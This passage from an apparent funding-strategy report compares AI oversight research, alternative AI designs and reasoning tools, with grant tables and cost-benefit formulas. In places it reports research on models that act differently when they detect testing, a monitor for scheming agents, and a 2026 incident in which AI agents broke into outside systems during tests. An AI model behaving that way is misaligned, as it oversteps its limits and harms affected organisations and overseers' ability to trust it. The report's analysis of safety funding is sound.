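AISI and the winners' institutions have described some of the awards in enough detail to classify them. Three of the ten below come from AISI's announcement and one from the ELLIS Institute, a research centre in Tübingen. Two more come from Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Brooks (2026) describes the other four, all Canadian, in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, but doesn't say whether they are among the 60.

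Projects are classified by what they would produce if they succeeded. A project counts as oversight if its result would help someone check, limit or correct an AI system built in the usual way. It counts as an alternative design if it would produce a different way of building or training AI, and as augmentation if it would produce a tool that helps a person reason or decide. Theory and data that could serve any of these purposes are classified as "other".

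| Award | Intended result | Class |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero | Scientist AI, a predictor without goals of its own | Alternative design |
| Silverstein and Ganguli | A training method with more predictable outcomes | Alternative design |
| Bergemann, Morris and colleagues | Rules and incentives for controlling deployed AI | Oversight |
| Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping | Ways to measure and reduce a model's awareness of tests | Oversight |
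| Jin | Guarantees for controlling groups of AI agents | Oversight |
| Jiang | Estimates of failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests | Oversight |
| Kong | Evidence on whether further training can reliably correct a deployed model | Oversight |
| Van Roy | A mathematical model of how training produces dangerous AI | Other |
| Duchi, Van Roy and Johari | An account of the data agents need to reflect people's honest preferences | Other |
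| Kahn | Simulated physics data for testing theories of how AI learns | Other |

Five of the ten fall under oversight, two under alternative designs and three under "other". Some could fit a different category, since Scientist AI is also meant to serve as a guardrail and the work on preferences might lead to a new way of training agents. But none could reasonably be called an augmentation tool.

The funder and the universities chose which projects to publicise, so these ten aren't a random sample. The call for proposals is better evidence of what the fund wanted. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* set two goals: to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and to design systems that don't attempt them. The first is close to oversight and the second to alternative designs. A tool that helps a civil servant weigh evidence would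 meet neither goal.

One possible exception is work on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on work too difficult for people to judge directly. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* says many of the call's questions were about this problem. Ought began with the same problem and ended up building a research tool, so some of the other awards could lead to augmentation tools too. AISI says it emphasized these questions because of its own teams' recent work, not because it thinks they matter most.

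The oversight projects also differ greatly from approval screens. Suppose a model breaks a safety rule once in a million conversations. A tester who runs 10,000 conversations has about a 99% chance of seeing no failure, and couldn't distinguish this model from one that fails a tenth as often. Jiang plans to estimate such rates with statistical tools designed for rare events. If that works, a regulator could compare models that look equally safe in ordinary tests. Users would benefit only if developers or regulators adopted the method.

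The ELLIS Institute's award pays five researchers to work full time for two years on models that behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. The researchers plan to publish their measurements, data and methods openly, so any developer could use them.

Bergemann, Morris and colleagues are studying how to control AI through rules and incentives, much as economists study contracts. Designers can make an AI system forget something, which an employer can't do with staff, and the project will examine whether this gives people new ways to influence an agent's behaviour.

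Silverstein and Ganguli are working on an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Existing optimisers can produce strong models, but developers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Theirs is designed so that the result follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training towards safer models. The researchers still have to show that it works at a meaningful scale and that better prediction gives them practical control.

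Bengio, LawZero's founder, is one of the Alignment Project's expert advisers. The UK AI Security Institute says that the advisers guide the fund's direction, while the reviewers and the moderation board select projects. There is no sign that Bengio helped choose his own project, but his advisory role makes LawZero's award weaker evidence of outside approval.

### Other funders and what they have promised

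Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has been the main philanthropic funder of alignment research for years. In 2025, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Coefficient's spending on technical alignment and oversight over the previous year at around $12 million. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research is now funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Redwood studies how to prevent AI systems from doing harm even if they try to. At the exchange rate in OpenAI's announcement, that grant is worth about as much as the whole Alignment Project. The grant may cover several years, so it doesn't show that Coefficient's annual spending has tripled.

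AI companies also fund outside research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs the AI Safety Fund. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grants worth more than $5 million in total. One went to Apollo Research for a monitor that looks for signs of scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues its own goals. The monitor checks the agent's actions and doesn't need access to the model's internal workings, so in principle a customer could use it without the developer's help.

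The OpenAI Foundation's money is harder to count. In October 2025 the foundation, which controls the company, announced a $25 billion commitment to health and "AI resilience", meaning protections against the risks of AI. It didn't say at the time how much would go to each or when it would spend the money. A total for AI safety that included the $25 billion would mean very little and would make every other funder look negligible.

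Other pledges are for computing rather than cash. Nvidia has promised computing for UK research, and *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) describes up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits on top of the Alignment Project's grants. Credits are valuable to a team training models but almost useless to one that needs to pay people to test an approval screen.

Some of the programmes whose names sound closest to augmentation fund something else. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* offers $10 million from an initiative led by ten philanthropies, in grants of $75,000 to $1 million. Although one of its aims is for AI to "enhance, rather than replace, workers", the money is for US communities that want a say over how people build, govern and use AI, including those that want to stop a particular use.

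A teachers' union could apply for money to design a lesson-planning assistant with its members, if the product was novel and filled a gap. A company that wanted to bring an existing reasoning tool into schools would probably be ineligible, because the call excludes projects that mainly promote adoption. It also excludes pure research, so a university couldn't apply just to test whether the assistant improved anyone's thinking. The call may fund a few augmentation tools, but the whole $10 million shouldn't be counted as funding for them.

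The Pro-Human AI Coalition brings together more than 50 organisations, including the Future of Life Institute and Project Liberty. It plans to coordinate policy, develop campaigns, and design a "Pro-Human AI Stack" that is safe, open and fair, though such a system could still do the user's thinking. The coalition could create demand for better tools, but a toolmaker can't count on it for funding.

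| Funder | Amount | Date | Status | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million | February 2026 | Awarded | Alignment research |
| Open Philanthropy | About $12 million | Year to mid-2025 | Granted | Technical alignment and oversight |
| Coefficient Giving | $36 million | Reported September 2026 | Granted | Redwood Research |
| AI Safety Fund | More than $5 million | 2025 | Awarded | Safety and security research |
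| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion, shared with health | October 2025 | Pledged | Protections against AI risks |
| Humanity AI | $10 million | September 2026 | Offered | Community-led work |

These rows shouldn't be added up. The Alignment Project's £27 million includes OpenAI's £5.6 million, which would be counted twice if OpenAI had its own row. Mozilla's offer of up to $500,000 for each of seven projects could total at most $3.5 million, and the awards could come to much less.

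Even headline figures for a single programme can mislead. CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation behind the four Canadian awards, announced a $1 million commitment. Brooks reports that each project was awarded $165,000 for one year, or $660,000 in total, and that a possible second year would bring the total to $1.32 million. An award also isn't the same as money spent. The Challenge Fund, for example, pays researchers monthly in arrears, after they report on their progress.

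### After the break-ins

Developers spend their own money on safety, and they spent more after their agents broke into outside systems in mid-2026. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents took part. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests.

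No user was approving these agents' actions one at a time, so a better permission prompt in a consumer product wouldn't have stopped them. Stronger isolation or a monitor that could recognise an attack and halt the test might have stopped them. The incidents strengthen the case for the first of AISI's two goals and for projects like Apollo's monitor. They provide very little evidence about whether the bookkeeper in the approval-screen experiment needs a clearer warning.

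Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. If each costs $300,000 a year, which is only a guess, the total is $45 million a year, more than the Alignment Project's entire funding. Not all of that work concerns agents. Still, a foundation that pays for a security feature Anthropic now wants badly will probably make it arrive only a few weeks sooner.

The same spending can make other grants more useful. When OpenAI needed outsiders to investigate the Hugging Face attack, it could call on Redwood, which Coefficient had funded. A funder that waited for the incident would have had to find and hire experts while the company was trying to explain what had happened. Paying to have those experts available beforehand probably added more than paying one more engineer to make repairs afterwards.

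In September Anthropic also promised to have outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. If the companies keep their word, these evaluators should have an easier time than the researchers who had to test auto mode without the developer's help. A foundation could pay the evaluators' salaries so that they don't depend on the developer, provided the developer guarantees them access and the right to publish.

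Stan points out that philanthropic money for scrutinising AI companies could rise and fall with the value of those companies. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American giving, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends, though this projection depends on OpenAI and Anthropic listing their shares. Donors who hold those shares would lose money if the scrutiny seriously damaged a company's reputation.

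### What companies have to provide

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It covers how companies supervise themselves, so a company could keep every promise in it without changing how users supervise agents.

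The accord could still affect the value of grants. Companies that intend to keep their promises will buy audits anyway, so a foundation shouldn't subsidise the basic ones. The foundation might instead help define what a good auditor checks, before the companies and their auditors settle on an easy standard.

The EU AI Act goes further by making human oversight a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for malfunctions and stay alert to their own tendency to trust the system's results too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a result and stop the system. Employers and others who use such a system must assign oversight to people with the right training and authority.

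A recruiter who gets a ranked list of 200 applicants must be able to reject the ranking. The law can require a button for that, but the recruiter may still accept every list. Planting errors in the lists, such as a strong candidate ranked near the bottom, would show how often the recruiter notices them.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amending law, in force since July, has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most everyday use of a coding agent falls outside both groups.

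The delay raises the value of early work a little. A grant made at the end of 2026 could bring an oversight feature to hiring software up to a year before the law requires it. Spending that year developing a test of whether overseers catch mistakes would probably do more good, because regulators and buyers could keep using the test after the deadline.

### Where money is plentiful and where it is scarce

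The most crowded work is what developers need to sell agents or avoid another break-in, including guardrails, isolation and basic approval controls. Live voice interfaces are also crowded, because investors and large companies are paying for them. Technical alignment research attracts much more grant money than it used to, but it isn't saturated if 41 proposals good enough for AISI's shortlist went unfunded.

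On a rough comparison, augmentation tools appear to receive less philanthropic funding than oversight. The Alignment Project, the Redwood grant and the AI Safety Fund total about $77 million. The known grants to Ought since 2018, the fellowship stipends and the Cosmos round described earlier total about $10 million at most, and part of Ought's share paid for oversight research. The augmentation total is surely incomplete, but closing the gap would take missing grants worth more than six times the known ones. Including the LawZero commitments would make the gap much wider.

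Private investors have put $31 million into Elicit and $2 billion into Thinking Machines Lab, and millions of people already use ordinary chatbots to think things through, so a reasoning tool that customers will pay for isn't obviously neglected. A foundation has more reason to fund tools for users who can't pay much, such as local councils or volunteer fact-checkers.

Very little of the $77 million seems to fund research on how ordinary users supervise agents. The approval-screen experiments ran on very small budgets, and none of the ten classified awards mainly tests an interface with people. There are also few trials of whether augmentation tools improve judgement. Supporters of either approach would need a similar trial with planted errors.

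The figures can't show whether filling a funding gap would do any good. An area may get little money because funders have overlooked it, or because people looked closely and found few promising projects. Developers rarely publish what they spend on supervising their own agents, so the figures leave out most of that spending, and some of the gaps may not be real.

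## Why strategists disagree

Augmentation tools get less philanthropic money than oversight, but this gap justifies funding them only if they can survive alongside agents. People in AI safety have debated that question since 2012, long before anyone sold a coding agent. The debate also affects whether funders expect agents to last and whether they see any point in backing an alternative.

### Karnofsky's tool AI and Gwern's reply

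The dispute began with *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, in which Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then helped to run, would not recommend the institute. The institute hoped to give a superintelligent AI safe goals, but Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 leading experts had checked the design, because a small mistake could be fatal and nobody could test the system first. He thought the institute had overlooked a safer option, which he called tool AI.

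Karnofsky said that tools and agents both start by calculating the action that would best achieve some aim, given the available data. A tool then explains that action and its likely results to the user, whereas an agent carries it out. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one. The driver can then change the settings or take another road. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can leave out the instruction to act. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, since nearly all software at the time could be used that way.

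He also wrote that a tool that needed more data could recommend how to collect it, and that people could let the tool skip particular review steps once those steps had proved reliable. Claude Code users do much the same when they write an allow-rule for a command they are tired of approving. A tool can therefore become an agent through a series of reasonable exceptions, without anyone deciding to build one.

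Others had told Karnofsky that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone that reckless would ignore theories of safe goals too, so the remedy was security to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He didn't discuss the ordinary customers who buy agents for convenience and now make up most of the market.

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools both economically and in intelligence. The economic argument is that waiting for a human slows the work. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading firm takes to make a decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the firm's speed. As AI gets faster, human review takes up a larger share of the time. Suppose an agent takes 50 minutes to write some code and a programmer takes 10 minutes to review it, so her review is a sixth of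 the total. If a later agent needs only 5 minutes, the same review is two-thirds of the total, and her employer has a much stronger reason to skip it.

Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players let the program suggest moves and picked among them. From around 2007, players increasingly lost because of their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game.

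The argument about intelligence is that a system learns better if it can choose what to learn from. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in recorded human games. It went from professional to superhuman strength only after it began playing against itself and exploring positions no human game had reached. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent with enough experience should at least match a tool at any task, because it can always restrict itself to giving advice and can learn when to do so.

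*Tools want to become agents* makes the related argument that if someone asks an AI tool for the best plan within their resources, the best plan may be to let the AI act, because the AI is one of those resources.

The organisations that set out to build alternatives have mostly moved toward agents, as Gwern would predict. Elicit has added agents that run on a schedule, Thinking Machines trained its newest model on long coding tasks, and LawZero describes agentic extensions as its current research direction. Each began with a reason to keep people involved in the work or to keep goals out of the AI, and each found that customers or researchers wanted the AI to do more.

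But Gwern's proof also helps those who favor tools, because if an agent can always restrict itself to advice, nobody has to build a less intelligent AI to support human-led use. A company can take the best agent available and have it present options. This product would still be slower than an agent that acts, so its customers would need a reason to spend their own time. It also wouldn't reassure Bengio, who worries about goals hidden inside the model, because the model would still be an agent. Funders who say they support "tools" may therefore want different things. LawZero's donors are paying for a different kind of model, while a funder of reasoning tools can use the ordinary kind but has to find people who want to think for themselves.

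### Aguirre and Buterin

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to settle the contest by law. In the essay *Keep the Future Human*, last revised in 2025, Aguirre (2023) argues for closing the "gates" to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. Its chapter *Engineering the future* defines the tools he would keep. He considers AI most dangerous when it is autonomous, general and highly capable at once. Of these three properties, an auction-bidding bot has only autonomy and AlphaGo has only high capability. He thinks systems with two of them would need careful management, and he would prohibit full AGI, which has all three.

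He also requires meaningful human control. People should make the important decisions, and any autonomous part of the system needs a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. LawZero's safety case attempts something similar, though nobody can yet fill in its numbers.

Aguirre thinks society would lose surprisingly little by holding off on AGI. Biologists with powerful tools could still speed up medicine, and many of the most capable AI systems are already narrow. He accepts that some cures would take longer, and calls this a real loss. But if AGI has benefits that tools can't provide, people can wait for them until someone can build it safely, whereas they may not recover from building it too soon.

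Aguirre's case is compatible with much of what Gwern says because it doesn't depend on tools winning in an open market. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. They disagree mostly about whether governments can withstand that pressure. The evidence so far favours Gwern, since the White House accord is voluntary and the European Union has postponed its rules on human oversight. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, Aguirre has since called for legal liability, limits on access and international cooperation to accompany purpose-built tools. A funder who accepts Aguirre's argument should probably pay for policy work as well as tools, because the tools may not last without it.

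Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, relies more on incentives. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) recommends building AI as tools now and later connecting people and AI more closely, for example through brain-computer interfaces, until the two form a single system. In the meantime, he would make users legally liable for harm their AI causes. They would then want what he calls "mecha suits for the human mind", which respond to the wearer's intentions, rather than systems that act independently.

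The usual objection to user liability is that many users couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI company could pay something, so companies would compete to reassure customers that they won't be sued. He accepts that developers and the firms that run AI services should carry some liability too. But his proposal could increase demand for oversight features as easily as for tools. A hospital worried about lawsuits might buy a reasoning tool, or an agent with a better guardrail and an insurance policy.

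In a post reproduced in CryptoRank's *Vitalik Buterin Slams Agentic AI Models, Prefers Open-Weight AI Models Instead* (2025), Buterin complained that developers try to make AI as agentic as possible. He argued that more paths for human input improve the output as well as safety, and expected this to remain true for quite a while.

Some economists make a similar case about jobs. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026) reports that Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) gives the example of radiology software designed for automation, which leaves the radiologist to choose between its best guess and her own judgement. A company could instead build software that works through a scan with her. Both articles describe well what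 an augmentation tool should do, but they don't show that hospitals will choose it over automation.

### Does a person still improve the result?

Experiments can test Buterin's claim about output. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. The combination did better than people alone, but on average it did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations also fell short of the better of the two on tasks that involved making a decision, while the results for tasks that involved creating something were more promising.

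The most important result for a funder was that people and AI working together tended to do better than either alone when the person was better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The same thing happened in chess, and it suggests that people will spoil more work as AI improves. However, the experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, before today's agents, and many gave people an AI's answer to accept or reject, only one way of working together.

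Studies from 2025 and 2026 fit the same pattern. In the test of dangerous commands, a person's approval would have added almost nothing to Anthropic's classifier. In the hiring experiment, the AI's reasoning led people to make less use of what only they knew. But human-written methods helped Magentic-UI's weak agent, people were better than an AI at fact-checking where the AI was less confident, and Claude Code sessions succeed more often when the user is an expert.

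These studies covered different tasks, so their results can't be combined into a new average, but they do suggest when Buterin is right. A person helps when she knows something the AI doesn't, such as that a library closed for repairs in the spring, or when the work depends on what she wants. She helps much less when she only rechecks something the AI already does well. Augmentation tools therefore have the best prospects in planning, judgement based on local knowledge, and decisions that someone must personally answer for. Elicit's patent attorney has a reason to follow the research as it goes, but few people have a reason to approve shell commands.

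### Are agents already locked in?

Aguirre and Buterin think society can still choose between tools and agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more pessimistic, arguing that training AI to be more effective also makes it more driven, and that companies build agents because users want them. Gwern similarly calls reliance on tools a "highly unstable equilibrium".

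Neither of these arguments is strictly about lock-in. If buyers choose agents for being cheaper and better, they will keep choosing them even if switching is easy.

For individual users, the cases show little sign of lock-in. Anthropic changed how users normally supervise Claude Code within months. Elicit now works inside two rival chatbots, and the YoloFS researchers connected their system to three companies' agents without asking permission. A programmer who wants to lead her own work can already do so with the product she has.

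The situation is different for companies such as Nuro, whose research agents run overnight and whose staff depend on having the agents' work ready to review in the morning. A firm that hires fewer junior programmers because agents write the code may find after a few years that none of its staff could lead the work without agents. That would resemble Britain's coal wagons more than a keyboard layout, but most firms haven't used agents long enough for us to know.

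Funding an alternative for its long-run effects makes sense only if lock-in is possible but hasn't happened yet. The money comes too late if firms are already committed to agents, and if nothing ever locks in, a human-led norm established this year could disappear next year. A reasoning tool can still be worth funding for its direct benefits, which don't depend on lock-in.

### Would companies build good oversight anyway?

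Companies have built features that let agents run longer, and several arrived at similar designs. They have shown less interest in features that slow an agent down to improve a person's judgement. Mitchell and colleagues likewise complain that developers measure speed, accuracy and throughput and treat oversight as a separate matter. From the same evidence, strategists will conclude that the market is working if they think guardrails prevent most of the harm, or that it is failing if they think people must keep their own judgement.

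The pattern also makes it unlikely that a grant will have both a high chance of adoption (*p* in the grant formula) and a long speed-up (*m*). If a company wants a feature, it will probably adopt it but would have built it soon anyway. If the company doesn't want the feature, a grant could bring it forward by years, but the company may never ship it. A funder who assumes both a high *p* and a high *m* needs to explain why the company would accept something it had no plans to build. The company might accept it if a good trial showed that the feature works, or if a law were about to require it.

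Forethought mentions another way to raise *p*, which is to get users to ask for a feature. Buterin's liability rules might do this without a funder having to build anything, and so might large customers that refuse to buy an agent until its maker publishes how often users catch planted errors.

### Do safer agents reduce harm or spread agents?

An oversight feature can reduce the harm from each session with an agent but also encourage people to use agents more. If it cuts harm per session by 40%, total harm still rises once the number of sessions grows by more than two-thirds. On this view, a funder who pays for safeguards is also paying to make agents acceptable, at the expense of human-led work.

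Some evidence supports the second effect. The Magentic-UI tester felt safe leaving the agent alone, and the developers said that safeguards would make them delegate more.

The first effect still seems larger for today's coding agents. Among flagged Claude Code sessions, those in auto mode contained serious unrequested actions much less often than those with manual approval. At face value, people would have to run 2.6 times as many sessions to cancel out the improvement. The comparison is weak, partly because of self-selection, but many users clearly weren't waiting for better safety, since a quarter of interactive sessions had begun with the checks off. For those users, a guardrail reduces harm without giving them much new reason to delegate.

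Cautious organisations may respond differently. A law firm that has banned agents might lift the ban once it can buy one with a respectable guardrail, and its staff would then do less of their own research. If the guardrail works and clients get good advice more cheaply, a funder who cares only about accidents will be pleased, but one who wants lawyers to keep reasoning for themselves will see the change as a loss.

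Funders would be wrong to leave agents unsafe so that people turn to tools. Users would be harmed in the meantime, and the incidents of 2026 don't suggest that this would work. After its models broke into outside systems, Anthropic tried to make its agents safer and kept selling them.

### Is there time for an alternative to matter?

Buterin considers the best objection to his approach to be that it takes too long. If AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, the objection goes, society can't wait for better tools to spread and must also slow down the dangerous work. If the danger were high and perhaps five years away, Buterin would start by supporting liability. If that wasn't enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could, for example, stop working unless three international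 bodies signed a weekly authorisation.

Strategists also disagree about whether to fund better products at all. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years may reasonably fund chip security or policy research instead of approval screens or reasoning tools.

The cases roughly show how long each approach takes. Auto mode went from preview to default in under five months. LawZero expects to demonstrate its first working products about two years after its launch, and Elicit reported 400,000 monthly users almost seven years after Ought's first large grant. If only five years remain, an organization like Ought founded now may mature too late, though it would start with much better language models. The Future of Life Foundation's fellows built prototypes in twelve weeks, but prototypes alone wouldn't change what a billion people consider normal.

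A tool can still matter quickly if it helps a few people with an urgent decision. A forecasting tool that twenty officials use during treaty negotiations can be useful without becoming a norm, so a funder should judge it by whether it will be ready in time and whether those officials will use it. Short timelines favour oversight of agents already in use and tools for specific decisions, and they count most heavily against grants meant to shift the whole market.

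### How the same formula gives opposite answers

A worked example shows how much these beliefs matter. All of its inputs are invented. Benefits and harms are in the same unit, and the funder has to choose its size.

Suppose an oversight feature has a 30% chance of adoption (*p* = 0.3), would reach 5 million users (*N*) and would avert one unit of harm per user per month (*h*). The grant is then expected to avert 1.5 million units of harm for each month it brings the feature forward.

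The alternative is a reasoning tool with a 10% chance of success (*p′* = 0.1). It would have 20,000 users (*n*), each gaining 5 units a month (*b*) for 24 months (*k*). Its direct benefit is 0.1 × 20,000 × 5 × 24, or 240,000 units. If human-led use became the norm, a billion people would gain one unit a month for 100 months, so *L* is 100 billion.

The two remaining inputs are *m*, the months the oversight grant gains, and Δq, the change in the chance that human-led use becomes the norm.

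| Months gained (*m*) | Shift in the odds (Δq) | Oversight grant | Alternative grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.00001 | 18 million | 1.24 million |
| 12 | 0.0001 | 18 million | 10.24 million |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 1.5 million | 1.24 million |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1.5 million | 10.24 million |

A funder who believes the assumptions in the first row should choose the oversight feature, which is worth more than 14 times as much as the tool. Under the assumptions in the last row, the tool is the better choice because it is worth almost seven times as much as the feature. The tool is worth more only when Δq is the larger value and funding speeds up the feature only briefly, because companies would soon build it anyway.

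The funder can learn something about *m* from how quickly companies have shipped similar features, but Δq is the hardest input in the formula to measure. Δq already accounts for the chance that the tool fails, so if only a success would shift the odds, a Δq of 0.0001 means a successful tool with 20,000 users would raise the chance of a worldwide norm by one in a thousand. A Δq of 0.00001 means it would raise that chance by one in ten thousand. I can't think of an experiment that would distinguish between these two values, yet choosing one over the other changes the result by 9 million units.

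The amount of time available affects both *L* and *k*. Suppose the last row assumed only 12 months in which any of this would matter. *L* would fall to 12 billion and *k* to 12, and the alternative would be worth 1.32 million units, slightly less than the oversight grant's 1.5 million.

The entrenchment worry would add a negative term to the oversight grant's estimated value. If the feature made agents more acceptable and so lowered the chance of a human-led norm by 0.000015, the loss would be 1.5 million units, which would cancel the benefit of a one-month speed-up. That drop in probability is no easier to measure than Δq. A funder who justifies tools by a speculative long-run benefit should also consider the speculative long-run harm of oversight, and treat both with the same doubt.

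A hybrid also gains from users who move to human-led work. With the same *b* and *k*, it adds 0.3 × 5 million × 5 × 24 × *r*, or 180 million × *r*, where *r* is the share of oversight users who move. In the last row, the hybrid overtakes the alternative once *r* exceeds about 4.9%. A trial could measure *r* but not Δq.

But *r* could also be negative. At −1%, the hybrid would lose 1.8 million units from users who stopped leading, more than the 1.5 million it would gain from averted harm. Records of agent use so far give little reason to assume *r* is close to 5%.

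### Whether to split the money

If half the money achieves half as much, a funder who thinks the first and last rows of the table are equally likely would do best on average by putting everything into oversight. The oversight grant is worth 9.75 million units on average and the alternative 5.74 million, so dividing the money equally is worth about 7.7 million. Many funders facing this much uncertainty would still give something to each approach.

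An equal split protects against a bad outcome because it is worth at least 5.87 million units in either case, while a funder who chose oversight could end up with only 1.5 million. Someone who has to answer to a board might accept a lower average for that protection. But a small foundation is one of many funders, and it doesn't need to balance its own donation if the field's total is balanced. The field already divides its money, though the total currently leans heavily towards oversight and technical alignment.

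Diminishing returns are a better reason to split funding between oversight and reasoning tools. The first well-run trial of an approval screen may change what everyone believes, but a tenth trial will mostly confirm earlier results. The funder should start funding reasoning tools when the first dollar spent on them would achieve more than the next dollar spent on oversight. LawZero is the clearest example, since another million dollars would now add very little to its government funding.

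The two approaches also need different people. An interface researcher who tests permission prompts well can't necessarily build a forecasting tool, and neither that researcher nor a tool builder can easily replace a mathematician working on a safety case. If a funder offers more money than the good teams in one area can use, it will end up supporting weaker teams. Spreading the money across areas lets the funder choose from more strong applicants.

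The argument against splitting is that many projects need a minimum amount to be useful. A small award can pay for a prototype but not a proper trial. If a funder divided $1 million among ten products, each might get enough to launch but too little to keep going after the first year. The funder would also have to assess ten teams in unfamiliar fields, and a small foundation may have only one or two people to do that.

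The minimum funding needed differs greatly between research and products. A $1 million budget could cover trials of both approval screens and live voice interaction, including staff costs, but keeping a product running for several years could use up the whole amount. Splitting the budget therefore makes much more sense for research than for product development, where the funder would usually do better to choose one team and fund it adequately.
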